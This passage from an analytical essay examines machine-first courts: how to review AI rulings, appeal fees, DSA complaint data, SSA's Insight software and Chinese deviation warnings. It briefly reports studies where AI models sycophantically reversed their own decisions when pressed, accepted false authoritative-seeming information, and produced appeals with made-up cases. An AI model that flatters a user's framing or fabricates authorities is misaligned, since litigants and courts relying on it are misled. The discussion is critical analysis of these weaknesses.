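A court might also consider letting the losing party ask the machine to reconsider before going to a judge. Suttle and Lillis tested something similar by having models decide a case without arguments and then showing them an argument for the other side. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw the case afresh with that argument, it reached the opposite result in 11–18% of trials. When the conversation also contained its earlier decision, it reversed that decision in 55–66%. GPT-5.1 was less likely to reverse a decision it could see. Whether a request to reconsider succeeded would therefore depend heavily on which model the court used, and the winning party would need a right to reply.

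*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found another weakness in legal language models. They tend to accept false information that seems authoritative when it conflicts with their existing knowledge, and larger models do so more. An opposing lawyer would normally check a suspicious precedent, but a tenant without a lawyer probably wouldn't, and in a machine-first system no judge would see it unless the tenant appealed.

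Both sides of a deposit dispute may soon use AI to write their arguments, which would narrow the gap in skill between them if their tools were equally good. If the landlord pays for a better tool, the tenant is more likely to lose the first ruling. If she does lose, she will have to write her appeal with the same weaker tool.

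## Should the human appeal start afresh or defer to the machine?

If the tenant appeals against the £150 deduction for the scorched worktop, the judge could decide afresh who pays or defer to the machine's ruling unless it is clearly wrong. Appeal courts usually defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, but most of their reasons for deferring depend on a person having already heard the case.

### Why appeal courts defer to trial judges

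*Anderson v. Bessemer City*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision reproduced on FindLaw, is a leading US statement of those reasons. A city committee passed over a woman and hired a man to run its recreation programmes. The trial judge found sex discrimination, partly because only the woman had faced serious questions about what her spouse thought of the job. An appeal court reread the record and disagreed. The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge because both readings were plausible, and an appeal court may reject a finding of fact only if it has a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake.

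The most familiar reason for deference is that the trial judge saw the witnesses. In *Anderson*, a committee member had made a remark to the successful candidate about his new bride, and the committee member's tone when she testified may have shown that she was joking. This reason does not apply when a machine rules on documents, because the appeal judge has the same documents. It may be weak even for human judges. In 2014, Justice Bell of the High Court of Australia noted that psychological research had long cast doubt on people's ability to tell from someone's manner whether they are being truthful. But *Anderson* requires deference even to findings based on documents alone, so the rule must have other justifications.

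Appeal courts defer to trial judges partly because the trial judge knows the evidence better. In *Fage UK Ltd and Another v Chobani UK Ltd and Another* (2014), the English judge Lewison said that a trial judge considers "the whole of the sea of evidence", while an appeal court is only "island hopping". This reason applies fairly well to a machine that has read all 20,000 pages of a construction file, but it is weak in a deposit dispute, where the appeal judge can read everything in half an hour. A good trial judge also adds to the record by asking questions. If the machine never asked the tenant for her own photographs from the day she moved in, it ruled on a poorer record than a judge might have had.

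The Supreme Court also reasoned that trial judges become expert at finding facts because they do it all the time. A machine could decide a million deposit cases without improving if nobody told it which ones it got wrong. However, a court can test the machine's accuracy. In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) proposes comparing machines with human judges by how well each matches the decisions of human appeal judges. The test is fair only if the appeal judges decide independently. They now defer to trial judges, which would inflate the trial judges' scores, and deferring to machines would inflate the machines' scores in the same way.

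The remaining reasons concern efficiency and finality. In a passage quoted by the legal blog Pink Tape, Lewison called a trial "the first and last night of the show" and said that repeating the trial judge's work would seldom change the result. A Canadian judgment excerpted by Alexi, a legal research service, adds that unlimited intervention on appeal would lead to more and longer proceedings. Cases have to end, and a landlord who wins £150 should know when the award is final. But these arguments depend on a judge having already spent time on the case. If a machine ruled in two minutes, the appeal is the first time any judge considers the dispute, so it duplicates no judge's work. Finality is a reason to make that hearing the last one on the facts, but not to limit what it can reconsider. Similarly, the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6* accepts more formal procedures in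 the highest courts, especially after two lower courts have each had full power to decide the case.

An appeal that starts afresh gives parties a reason to hold evidence back. A landlord could give the machine little evidence, read the tenant's whole case and the ruling, and then present the best evidence to the judge. The court could make a party who does this pay the other side's costs.

Schlegel, in *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, asks "why would we ever give deference to a bot?" He sees a strong case for reviewing facts afresh even when AI has only influenced a human judge's ruling, though he accepts that this would add to appeal courts' workload. For rulings that a judge has signed, *Anderson* suggests a narrower test. The trial judge in that case had asked the winning side's lawyer to draft the findings. The Supreme Court has criticised judges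 who copy such drafts word for word, but it saw no reason to review these findings more strictly, because the judge had stated the essential conclusions first, the losing side had been able to object to the draft, and the final version differed considerably from it. A judge who decides a case before asking a machine for a draft could meet the same conditions, and would then have a much stronger claim to deference than one who signs whatever the machine produces.

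### Deferring on accuracy and starting again on fairness

Cohen and colleagues would base the kind of review on whether the person or the machine is better at the question. If only accuracy is at issue, as when deciding whether a spot on an X-ray needs a closer look, the machine may be better, and the reviewer should overrule it only for clear error. If the model may be unfair, or may measure or predict the wrong thing, they suggest a fresh review, which could cover the whole model and not just one patient's result.

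In the deposit dispute, suppose the machine found from a dated invoice that the landlord last painted seven years ago. This is a question of accuracy, so the finding would stand unless the machine had plainly misread the invoice. If the tenant also complains that the machine routinely gives more weight to inventory firms, which landlords pay, than to tenants' own photographs, that is a complaint about the model. The judge would consider it afresh, preferably with other tenants' cases at hand. The £150 is harder to classify. Careful judges could choose different figures, so nobody can show that the machine is more accurate than the judge, which favours fresh review.

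Factual complaints can't always be separated from complaints of bias. In the dispute over who scorched the worktop, the machine's finding may depend on the same bias the tenant is complaining about. A judge with a single file often can't tell an isolated mistake from a flaw in the model. Lawyers would also learn to describe every factual complaint as bias, because that would get their clients a fuller hearing.

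The proposal also assumes that the machine is better on questions of accuracy. A court can check this for invoice dates but not easily for who is lying. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, would have courts presume that the technical side of a US government agency's decisions was reasonable if the agency had tested and monitored its AI system and obtained independent verification. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw. This is a sounder basis for deference than a general belief that machines are accurate, but audits mostly measure average performance. A system that is right in 95% of cases might well pass, and the tenant's case could be among the other 5%.

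### Counting the mistakes

A calculation with invented rates shows when each kind of review does better. A machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 1,000 wrong. Losers challenge 20% of the wrong rulings and 3% of the right ones, which makes 470 appeals, 200 of them against wrong rulings. A judge on fresh review gets 10% of cases wrong, whatever the machine decided. A judge on deferential review corrects half the wrong rulings and overturns 2% of the right ones. The last two columns show what would happen if every loser appealed.

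| | 470 appeals, fresh | 470 appeals, deferential | 10,000 appeals, fresh | 10,000 appeals, deferential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong rulings the judge leaves in place | 20 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Right rulings the judge overturns | 27 | 5 | 900 | 180 |
| Appealed cases that end up wrong | 47 | 105 | 1,000 | 680 |
| Wrong rulings nobody appeals | 800 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| All mistakes | 847 | 905 | 1,000 | 680 |

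Fresh review leaves 47 of the 470 appealed cases wrong, and deference leaves about 105. If everyone appeals, deference does better, with 680 mistakes compared with 1,000 under fresh review. The result reverses because about 43% of the 470 appeals concern wrong rulings, but only 10% do when everyone appeals. In that case, a judge reviewing afresh corrects 900 wrong rulings but overturns 900 right ones, so the court pays for 10,000 hearings and ends up with as many mistakes as the machine made alone.

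Fresh review therefore works better than deference when appeals are selective and the reviewer is good. At these rates, it is better as long as more than one appeal in six concerns a wrong ruling. If losers still appealed 200 wrong rulings, they could appeal up to about 11% of the right ones before deference became the better choice. The court's choice will also affect which rulings are appealed, since the promise of a fresh hearing attracts weak appeals and a deferential standard discourages some good ones.

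Fresh review of the 470 cases beats deference only if the judge gets fewer than about 22% of them wrong. Appealed cases are probably harder than average, so judges may do worse on them than their usual error rate suggests. The choice also affects who suffers from the mistakes. Fresh review takes a correct ruling away from 27 winners, compared with five under deference, but under deference the judge upholds wrong rulings against 100 people.

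### Should the judge see the machine's reasons?

A judge who reads the machine's ruling before the evidence may anchor on it, so a review that is meant to start afresh can become deferential. US law guards against this when the first decision-maker is a human arbitrator. When a federal trial court sends a case to arbitration, either party has 30 days to demand a new trial, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* (2023). The court must keep the award from any judge who might hear the case until the case is over. With narrow exceptions, nobody may introduce evidence at the new trial that an arbitration took place. If neither party demands a trial, the award becomes a judgment that nobody can appeal.

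A machine-first court could copy this system. The judge would receive the photographs, the tenancy agreement and both sides' arguments, but not the figure of £150. The tenant would have to argue her case again instead of attacking the machine's ruling, and court staff would have to remove any mention of that ruling from the file. Deferential review can't work this way, because a judge has to read a ruling to decide whether it is clearly wrong. A court that chooses deference therefore has to accept some risk of anchoring.

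Blind review also discards useful work. In the debt cases that Worledge and colleagues studied, AI recommendations with citations helped most with requirements that involved searching many documents, where they cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. A court could keep much of this benefit by giving the judge the machine's index of the evidence, with links to each page, but withholding its conclusions. The parties should be able to add to the index, since an omission could mislead the judge.

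Once the judge has recorded a decision, the court could open the machine's ruling and compare the two. If the judge had misread a date, the comparison might reveal it, and the judge could correct the decision with a note explaining the change. The comparison would also help the court find out where the machine went wrong.

### What the machine has to leave behind

A judge who reviews one case afresh needs little more than the evidence, but a judge who defers needs to know whether the machine deserves deference. Its stated reasons may not settle that because, as Posner suspects, they may not be what produced the ruling. Caputo suggests checking them against the system's behaviour in similar cases. If the ruling cites the landlord's inventory, the court could run the case again without it. If the machine still deducts £150, the inventory probably wasn't decisive.

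That test requires the file exactly as the machine received it, the instructions, the settings and the same version of the model. If a court rents its model, the vendor may withdraw that version before the appeal. Caputo would also require a dossier on each system, covering what it decides, where its data came from, how well it performs for different groups, how it has changed and who is responsible for it. If a vendor claimed that some of this was a trade secret, the court could let the challenger's experts see it in confidence.

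In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026) makes a similar proposal for arbitration by AI alone. If Congress authorised such awards, Evans would let courts examine how the system worked as well as the award itself, and would add malfunction, systematic bias and processing failures to the grounds for review. The existing grounds include corruption and partiality, which fit a machine poorly.

Courts should supply this record automatically, because the parties can rarely obtain it themselves. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI* explains that Canadians who accuse a judge or tribunal of handing a decision to a machine face the complex task of establishing how the decision-maker used the machine, what data informed it and how much it influenced the result. Courts can't expect a tenant contesting £150 to do that. This is another argument for reviewing small claims afresh, since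 the tenant can then win without proving anything about the software.

### Correcting the machine and its past rulings

A successful appeal corrects one ruling but leaves the machine as it was. Meta, the owner of Facebook, keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break its rules, and its software automatically removes matching posts. Meta wrongly added a cartoon of police violence in Colombia to one of these banks. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, 215 users appealed and 98% succeeded. Yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the board took up one user's case, after which Meta also restored other copies.

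The board asked Meta to limit the time between flagging a suspect entry and removing it. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* reports early tests of a "hygiene sweep", which uses patterns in appeals to find the causes of wrongful removals. Courts would need something similar from the start, with a named official who investigates every reversal and decides whether the fault could affect other cases.

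One advantage of machine errors is that a court can often reproduce them. Suppose a judge discovers that the machine read 04/12/2019 on a decorator's invoice as 12 April instead of 4 December. The court could search for earlier cases that depended on dates in this format, rerun them on a corrected version of the machine and identify those that come out differently. Tracing the same mistake through a human judge's past cases would be much harder.

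It is less clear what the court should do with the rulings it finds. Caputo points out that setting aside every decision by a faulty system could affect millions of people, many of them unharmed by the fault. He suggests it may be better to send decisions back for correction while leaving them in force, unless the system systematically denied benefits to eligible people. In a private dispute, reopening a case also hurts a winner who has done nothing wrong and may have spent the money. A court could contact the parties only where the corrected result differs, and give the loser a fixed period to ask for a new decision. If recovering the money would be unfair to the winner, the state has good reason to compensate the loser, because the state chose the machine.

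Using reversals to retrain the machine is riskier than using them to find faults. In the illustrative calculation, a judge who starts afresh reverses 207 of the 470 rulings, and 27 of those reversals (13%) are mistakes. A judge who defers to the machine reverses only about 105, but just five of those reversals are mistakes, so the machine gets fewer but more reliable corrections. Under either kind of review, the machine would learn only from rulings that somebody appealed. If landlords appeal more readily than tenants, most corrections may favour landlords, and so may the retrained machine. To avoid this, a court could retrain the machine on judges' fresh decisions in a random sample of all cases, including those nobody appealed.

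## Who appeals, and what happens to mistakes nobody challenges?

In the example of 10,000 machine rulings, losers appealed 200 of the 1,000 wrong ones. The choice between fresh and deferential review affects those 200 but not the other 800. How many mistakes a machine-first court corrects therefore depends mostly on who appeals.

### Shavell's case for leaving appeals to the losers

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains why a legal system might let the losing party decide whether to appeal. Losers often know things the court does not. The tenant knows whether she scorched the worktop, so she has a good idea whether the £150 deduction was a mistake. If losers appeal wrong rulings more readily than correct ones, appeal judges get a small number of cases, a high share of which contain mistakes. Reviewing those cases can be cheaper than making every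 first ruling more accurate.

A fee can discourage appeals against correct rulings while leaving appeals against wrong ones worthwhile. Suppose an appeal judge reverses 90% of wrong rulings and 10% of right ones. Appealing over £150 is then worth £135 on average to a tenant whose ruling was wrong, and £15 to one whose ruling was right. If an appeal costs £50 in fees and time, only the first tenant has a reason to bring it. More generally, let *x* be the amount at stake, *p* and *q* the chances that the judge reverses a wrong and a right ruling, *c* the money value of the time and trouble, and *f* the fee. The court wants to set *f* so that *q* × *x* < *c* + *f* < *p* × *x*.

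| Amount at stake | Value of appealing a right ruling | Value of appealing a wrong ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £50 | £5 | £45 |
| £150 | £15 | £135 |
| £1,200 | £120 | £1,080 |
| £20,000 | £2,000 | £18,000 |

No flat fee suits disputes of every size. A £50 fee deters anyone with £50 at stake, however wrong the ruling, but does little to discourage a company from bringing a weak £20,000 appeal. A fee of 20% of the amount in dispute would work at every size if appealing had no other cost, but writing an appeal takes time even when the sum is tiny. If that time is worth £50, a person with £50 at stake gains nothing by appealing even without a fee, so the court would have to pay them to do it. Deferential review makes setting a fee even harder. If the judge corrects only half of the wrong rulings, appealing a wrong £150 ruling is worth £75 on average, so costs of £80 would deter everyone.

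In *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Edward Schwartz questioned the idea that only people with good grounds would appeal. If they did, a judge could infer from the appeal itself that the ruling was wrong and reverse it without reviewing the case. Once losing parties noticed this, they would all appeal. In *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, Shavell (1996) did not see this as a problem, because appeal judges in his model consider only what happened at trial. Courts can require their judges to do that, so the objection seems to make the model less elegant but not much less useful.

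### What losers don't know, and what stops them

A bigger problem is that many losers can't tell whether the ruling was wrong. The tenant remembers the worktop, but she may not know that her landlord can't charge her for a new worktop to replace an old one. If she thinks her chance of winning is 30% when it is really 90%, an appeal over £150 looks worth £45 to her, so a £50 fee stops her. When losers guess like this, a fee reduces the number of appeals without increasing the share that are justified.

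People are reluctant to sue over small sums even when they know they are right. In Germany, losing a court case over €500 or less costs about €450 in court and lawyers' fees, according to *Erforschung der Ursachen des Rückgangs der Eingangszahlen bei den Zivilgerichten* (Ekert, Meller-Hannich and colleagues, 2023), a study for the federal justice ministry. The study also cites airline passengers, who became much more willing to claim small amounts once they no longer risked paying costs.

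Fear and illness also stop good appeals as easily as bad ones. A tenant who needs a reference from her landlord may let the £150 go. In some benefits systems a tribunal can cut an award as well as raise it, so a claimant who received too little risks getting even less by appealing. Someone who spends three weeks in hospital will miss a two-week deadline.

### Complaints about social media decisions

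Most of the data on people challenging machine decisions comes from online platforms in the EU. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads there in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them by software without any human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users complain to the platform free of charge. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints and forbids platforms from deciding them by automated means alone. This resembles a court where a machine decides first and a human hears appeals, except that the company reviews its own decisions and restoring a post usually takes nothing away from anyone else.

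*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. The platforms fully or partly reversed themselves in 17.7 million, or 39.1%. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a lower figure, 30% of 165 million appealed decisions, for the law's first two years. The two totals may not cover the same services, so the difference doesn't show that platforms got worse.

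Article 20(6) doesn't specify how closely a person must look at each complaint. TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025, when it had about 3,700 moderators for the EU. If all of them had worked only on complaints, each would have decided around 33 per working day. That pace would leave enough time to watch a short video properly, but the same people also moderate everything else.

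Users can take a dispute further, to a certified outside body, but very few do. In that half-year they submitted 14,989 disputes, about one for every 1,800 complaints that platforms had rejected. Price can't be the whole explanation, because at least one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, charges users nothing. But it takes 65 days on average, and its decisions don't bind the platform.

The outside bodies ruled against the platforms in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* leaves open whether that reflects stronger cases or platforms reviewing their own decisions too generously. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) suggests another explanation. Of the centre's roughly 10,300 decisions, 72% went to the user by default because the platform never sent the disputed content. In the cases it could examine, the centre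 overturned the platform 59% of the time. For suspended accounts the figure was 35%, based on fewer than 150 decisions.

Shavell's argument also depends on losers being able to tell the reviewer what they know. If a tenant could only click "I disagree", the judge would have no more information than the machine had. The European Commission has made a preliminary finding that Meta's appeal system makes it difficult for users to explain or support their complaints, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. The problem may extend beyond Meta, since KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* lists complaint handling among the duties on which auditors gave platforms the most negative opinions.

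### Why a high success rate isn't an error rate

TikTok's automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct 97.6% of the time when later checked, according to the trade news site Global Dating Insights. Yet TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of the complaints it resolved in the same period. Both figures could be right, because users choose what to complain about. If both covered the same set of decisions, a wrongly removed post would have been about 35 times as likely to draw a complaint as a rightly removed one, which would strongly support Shavell.

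The number of reversals doesn't match an error rate of 2.4%, though. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions. If it removed roughly as many uploads as in the following half-year, that error rate would mean only about 2.5 million mistakes. The complaints probably cover much more than removed uploads, such as suspended accounts, or else the checks missed many mistakes. The 97.6% accuracy figure would also be less reassuring if TikTok counts a removal as correct whenever nobody successfully challenges it.

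Two invented tribunals show how little a success rate reveals, even if the appeal judges never make a mistake:

| | Tribunal A | Tribunal B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine rulings | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong rulings | 200 | 3,000 |
| Appeals against wrong rulings | 100 | 150 |
| Appeals against right rulings | 100 | 150 |
| Success rate on appeal | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong rulings nobody appeals | 100 | 2,850 |

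Reversals as a share of all rulings are hardly more useful, because they miss every mistake that nobody appeals. They come to 1% and 1.5%, while the real error rates are 2% and 30%, respectively.

German payment orders show that silence is just as hard to interpret. Over 20 million of the Stuttgart court's roughly 30 million cases led to an enforcement order, according to Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024), so at most about a third ended with an objection before that stage. The true share must be lower, because this third also includes debtors who paid and creditors who gave up. The true share matters to the ordinary courts because, at the 2025 caseload reported by JM NRW, the justice ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, each percentage point would mean about 18,000 objections a year in that state alone.

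Objecting is fairly easy. The court encloses an objection form with the order and another with the enforcement order, and a debtor who loses the form can write a letter instead, according to Šijanski and Barber in *The German order for payment procedure (Mahnverfahren)*. German law also accepts late objections until the court issues the enforcement order, according to the European e-Justice Portal. But a debtor who doesn't object may owe the money, may not have opened the letter, or may be afraid of paying €450 to argue about €200. The creditors are better prepared. In Baden-Württemberg, companies, lawyers and debt collectors filed about 91% of the applications in 2023, and private citizens filed under 5%. If only 2% of Stuttgart's enforcement orders were for money nobody owed, that would be 400,000 mistakes, and the court's statistics would not show them.

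### Checking the cases nobody appealed

A court can estimate how many mistakes it is missing by drawing unappealed cases at random and having judges decide them again without seeing the machine's ruling. In the example of 10,000 rulings, losers appealed 470, which leaves 9,530 unappealed cases with 800 mistakes among them, or 8.4%. A sample of 400 would contain about 34 mistakes. If the judges found them all, the court could estimate the error rate among unappealed cases at between 6% and 12%. At half an hour per file, checking the sample would take 200 hours, compared with nearly 4,800 for every unappealed case.

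Auditors make mistakes too, and these inflate the machine's measured error rate. A judge who gets 10% of cases wrong would disagree with the machine in about 67 of the 400 files, because the machine ruled correctly in most of them and the judge's mistakes there would count as disagreements. The court would then report an error rate of 17%, twice the true one. If three judges decided each file and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would lower the reported rate to about 11%, at three times the cost. A cheaper fix is to have a second judge decide only some of the files, use the two judges' disagreements to estimate how often judges err, and adjust the reported rate.

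A court can also test Shavell's theory directly by combining an audit with the results of appeals. In the example, it would find that losers appeal about 20% of wrong rulings and 3% of right ones. It could calculate these rates separately for landlords and tenants, or for people with and without lawyers. If tenants appealed 5% of the wrong rulings against them and landlords 40%, the court would know that its appeal system was failing tenants. Calculating separate rates requires a larger sample, preferably with extra files from the groups that rarely appeal.

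Caputo makes the related argument that a government agency can reuse one evaluation of an AI system across many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of cases. Appeals don't have that advantage, since each one takes a judge's time. But an audit helps only the few people whose files are sampled, unless the court uses what it learns to fix the machine and look for similar cases.

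### Fees, help and automatic review

Cohen and colleagues say the right design depends on how well the people deciding whether to appeal can judge the merits. That is a sensible way to choose between the fees and the appeal assistants they propose. They also suggest charging the loser automatically or paying people who win.

When losers do know how strong their cases are, a fee that the court refunds if the appeal succeeds works much better than an ordinary one. In the earlier £150 dispute, ignoring the cost of time, an ordinary fee deters weak appeals but not good ones only if it is between £15 and £135. A refundable fee does so anywhere from about £17 to £1,350, because a tenant with a wrong ruling gets her money back nine times in ten. She still has to pay the fee upfront, and if the court waives it for people who can't pay, it loses the deterrent in those cases. Any fee also risks leaving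 poorer litigants with the machine's ruling while richer ones pay for a judge.

Cohen and colleagues compare payments for winners to a US law that gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers. In a small dispute, a payment could solve the problem that fees make worse. If the court paid £100 to everyone who won an appeal, appealing a wrong £50 ruling would be worth £135 instead of £45, enough to cover an hour or two of the tenant's time. Appealing a correct ruling would be worth only £15. The court would bear some of the cost of its machine's mistakes, which seems fair.

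People who can't judge the merits of an appeal need help more than incentives. Cohen and colleagues expect assistants to matter most for vulnerable people, who may find it hard to challenge a decision that seems authoritative. An assistant who spends 15 minutes with a tenant can tell her that the landlord isn't entitled to a new worktop, or that her case is hopeless. Organisations can also help. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes from groups as well as individuals, and credits user groups with making March 2026 its busiest month. A tenants' union could similarly file appeals for members who are afraid to appeal alone.

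Automatic review, for example of every case worth over £5,000, doesn't depend on the loser appealing. But as when everyone appeals, most of the rulings the judge sees are right, so fresh review reduces errors only where judges are more accurate than the machine. An audit can show where that is true.

### When an appeal costs nothing to write

AI tools that write appeals remove much of the effort that now discourages weak ones. They also help people with good cases who would never have managed the paperwork. Suppose losers start to appeal 40% of wrong rulings instead of 20%, and 15% of right ones instead of 3%. The court gets 1,750 appeals instead of 470. With the same judge on fresh review, total mistakes fall from 847 to 775, so 1,280 extra hearings prevent 72 mistakes, or about one for every 18 hearings. If the court can hear only 500 appeals a year, its backlog grows by two and a half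 years' work every year, delaying good appeals along with weak ones.

The DSA complaints give a rough idea of what happens when appeals are nearly free. Platforms reversed themselves in 39% of them, so such complaints need not be mostly baseless. YouTube's figures are less encouraging. It reversed about 670,000 decisions in the second half of 2025 but imposed 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints. Either it received a great many hopeless complaints or it penalised people too readily, and it was judging complaints about its own decisions. A court that wanted to penalise abusive appeals would need someone independent to decide which appeals are abusive.

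AI could also give litigants the knowledge that Shavell's theory assumes they have. A tool that read the ruling and estimated the tenant's chance of winning at 10% would discourage a weak appeal more gently than a fee, while an estimate of 90% might give her the confidence to go ahead. A company that sells appeals has little reason to give her a low estimate, so the court might have to provide the tool for free. The tool should run on a different model from the one that made the ruling, because the same model may repeat its mistake and discourage a good appeal.

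Article 20(6) bars platforms from letting software dismiss weak appeals. A machine-first court has a stronger reason to avoid this, even if it still has too many appeals, because software could otherwise decide against a tenant and then dismiss her appeal without a judge ever hearing her case.

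## What happens when a machine checks a judge's ruling?

Litigants also leave many mistakes by human judges unchallenged, and software can check for some of them. The effect of a check depends on when the software reports the result and who sees it.

| Kind of check | Timing | Who sees the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private check | Before the judge issues the ruling | Only the judge |
| Supervised warning | Before the judge issues the ruling | The judge and a superior |
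| Audit | After the rulings, usually many at once | Court managers or an appeal body |
| Litigant's opinion | After the ruling, before the deadline to appeal | One of the parties |

### Checking a finished judgment

Sir Colin Birss, a judge of the Court of Appeal in England and Wales, uploads his finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check them for inconsistencies, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). He said the chatbot isn't always right but often finds places where he could be clearer. He added that a clerk or judicial assistant could do the same work, but the chatbot does it in seconds.

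Using AI to check a ruling is low-risk because the judge has already decided the case and written the reasons. Suppose the deposit judge writes in one paragraph that the landlord last painted in 2018, but calculates the age of the paint from 2019 in another. The chatbot would probably flag the mismatch, and the judge could compare the two paragraphs in a few seconds. But if both paragraphs give 2019 and the decorator's invoice shows 2018, the chatbot would need the case file as well as the judgment to detect the error. It would also need the file to detect that the judge had overlooked the tenant's photograph.

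A machine can catch serious mistakes in a ruling by comparing it with other records. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, describe an order by a US federal judge that attributed made-up quotations to the defendants and reported that motions to dismiss had failed when they had succeeded. Software that compared the order with the documents it referred to could have found both mistakes.

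### Insight at the US Social Security Administration

Roughly 1,500 administrative law judges at the Social Security Administration (SSA) hear appeals from people who were refused disability benefits. A judge typically gives instructions to a decision writer, who drafts the decision and returns it for review. Software called Insight checks the draft for about 30 kinds of problem, as Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*. If a draft relies on a rule for older claimants, for example, Insight can look up the claimant's date of birth and flag the rule if it doesn't apply. Insight doesn't recommend an outcome or a specific correction. The checks are easier to automate because the agency's rules require certain findings in a fixed order.

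Staff at the agency's appeals office also run Insight on decisions that judges have already issued. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) describes an internal study of about 50,000 of the office's cases. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't, and took 4.7 fewer days per case. Their superiors returned 12.6% of their cases for quality problems, compared with 21.5% for non-users. In a second study of two types of flag, more than 86% of the flags were correct.

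These results are encouraging, but the analysts chose whether to use Insight, and the more careful ones may have been more likely to use it. Some of the errors they recorded may also not have been real. The return rates are better evidence because a superior, not the analyst, judged the work. But the superiors used Insight themselves about a quarter of the time, so some may have approved an analysis because they had seen the same flags. The 86% figure also doesn't measure how many errors Insight missed.

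The evidence is weaker for the hearing offices, where Insight could prevent a mistake before the claimant receives the decision. The Inspector General could not determine whether drafts had improved there or whether the appeals office sent fewer cases back, because the agency hadn't collected the data. Of 70 users at the hearing level who answered a survey, seven said Insight made them faster and 16 said it made them slower. One user explained that most of the feedback came after a draft was complete, so acting on it meant rewriting. Across both levels, 80% of users found the flags accurate, although the agency's disability policy office had never reviewed them. Formal evaluations were still limited in 2022, according to Glaze and colleagues. The agency still listed the tool in a federal data catalogue entry updated in March 2025.

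At first, the agency made Insight mandatory for decision writers only when a decision was wholly in the claimant's favour. This filled a gap, because a claimant who wins has no reason to appeal and these hearings have no opposing party to do so. But if software checks only awards, granting a claim becomes slightly more trouble than refusing it, which could influence an overworked judge.

The appeals office has also audited past rulings. It mapped the most common reasons for sending cases back and examined how individual judges handled evidence and rules. Nearly all the errors were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts that usually produced an acceptable result. Some of the rules were unclear, and the office made hundreds of changes to its procedural guidance. Checking a single draft would be unlikely to reveal an unclear rule, since the problem shows up only when many judges misread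 the same rule.

### Deviation warnings in Chinese courts

Insight compares a decision with the agency's rules and records, while several Chinese systems compare a judge's draft with other judges' rulings. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) describes one of them, Faxin 2.0, a national platform launched in 2020. If a judge drafts an award of 200,000 yuan when awards in similar cases ranged from 80,000 to 150,000, the system warns the judge, records the warning under the judge's account and puts the case in a queue for a superior to review. The parties see the final judgment and its reasons, but not the range, the warning or any changes that followed the review.

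Accounts differ on whether a judge who disagrees with the machine must justify it. According to a University of Cologne (2026) blog post, judges must justify the disagreement to the court's leadership before they can proceed. Ferrari and colleagues report that judges who disagree with an AI ruling must explain why in writing "in some contexts". According to the Jamestown Foundation, the platform in the city of Yibin sends warnings to a higher court, where a person decides whether the case needs supervision. If it does, the higher court guides the lower one. This could weaken the right of appeal, because the loser may have to appeal to the same court that guided the ruling.

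*The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), issued by the Supreme People's Court, says that AI results are for reference only and that users may decline AI assistance. But it also tells courts to develop warnings about departures from the usual standards, as part of judicial management. A judge is much less free to ignore a warning if a manager also receives it. In March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, warned that relying on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

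It is hard to tell how closely practice follows these descriptions. Lim and Akdemir caution that they are describing the systems' design and stated aims. For the warnings and the logging, they cite a Supreme People's Court white paper from 2019, the year before Faxin 2.0 came out. Ferrari and colleagues give a similar account of Faxin, but they took it from a draft of Lim and Akdemir's article, so it isn't independent confirmation. The Diplomat (2019) reported that some courts had tried to develop "abnormal judgment" warnings. The South China Morning Post later reported that the national system "alters perceived human errors" in verdicts, which would go well beyond a warning.

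### When a litigant asks for the opinion

A tenant who loses before a human judge can upload the ruling to a chatbot and ask whether to appeal. Her choice of question and documents can distort the answer. If she writes that the judge ignored her photograph, when the judge discussed it and found it unconvincing, the chatbot may treat her claim as true. Ho and Martin saw this happen when they had a model answer questions from a real appeal. One question misstated an important precedent, and the model based its reasoning on the false version. The tenant would get a more useful answer by uploading the whole ruling and both sides' evidence and asking who should have won, without revealing which side she is on.

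AI can also produce a long appeal with little substance. James Mellor, a High Court judge who spoke at the same event as Birss, had ruled against Craig Wright, who claimed to have invented bitcoin. Mellor said Wright then filed 900 pages of grounds for appeal that contained many made-up cases. Birss pointed out that other AI-written filings are partly correct and can be cogent, so courts can't dismiss them all.

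### What a disagreement means

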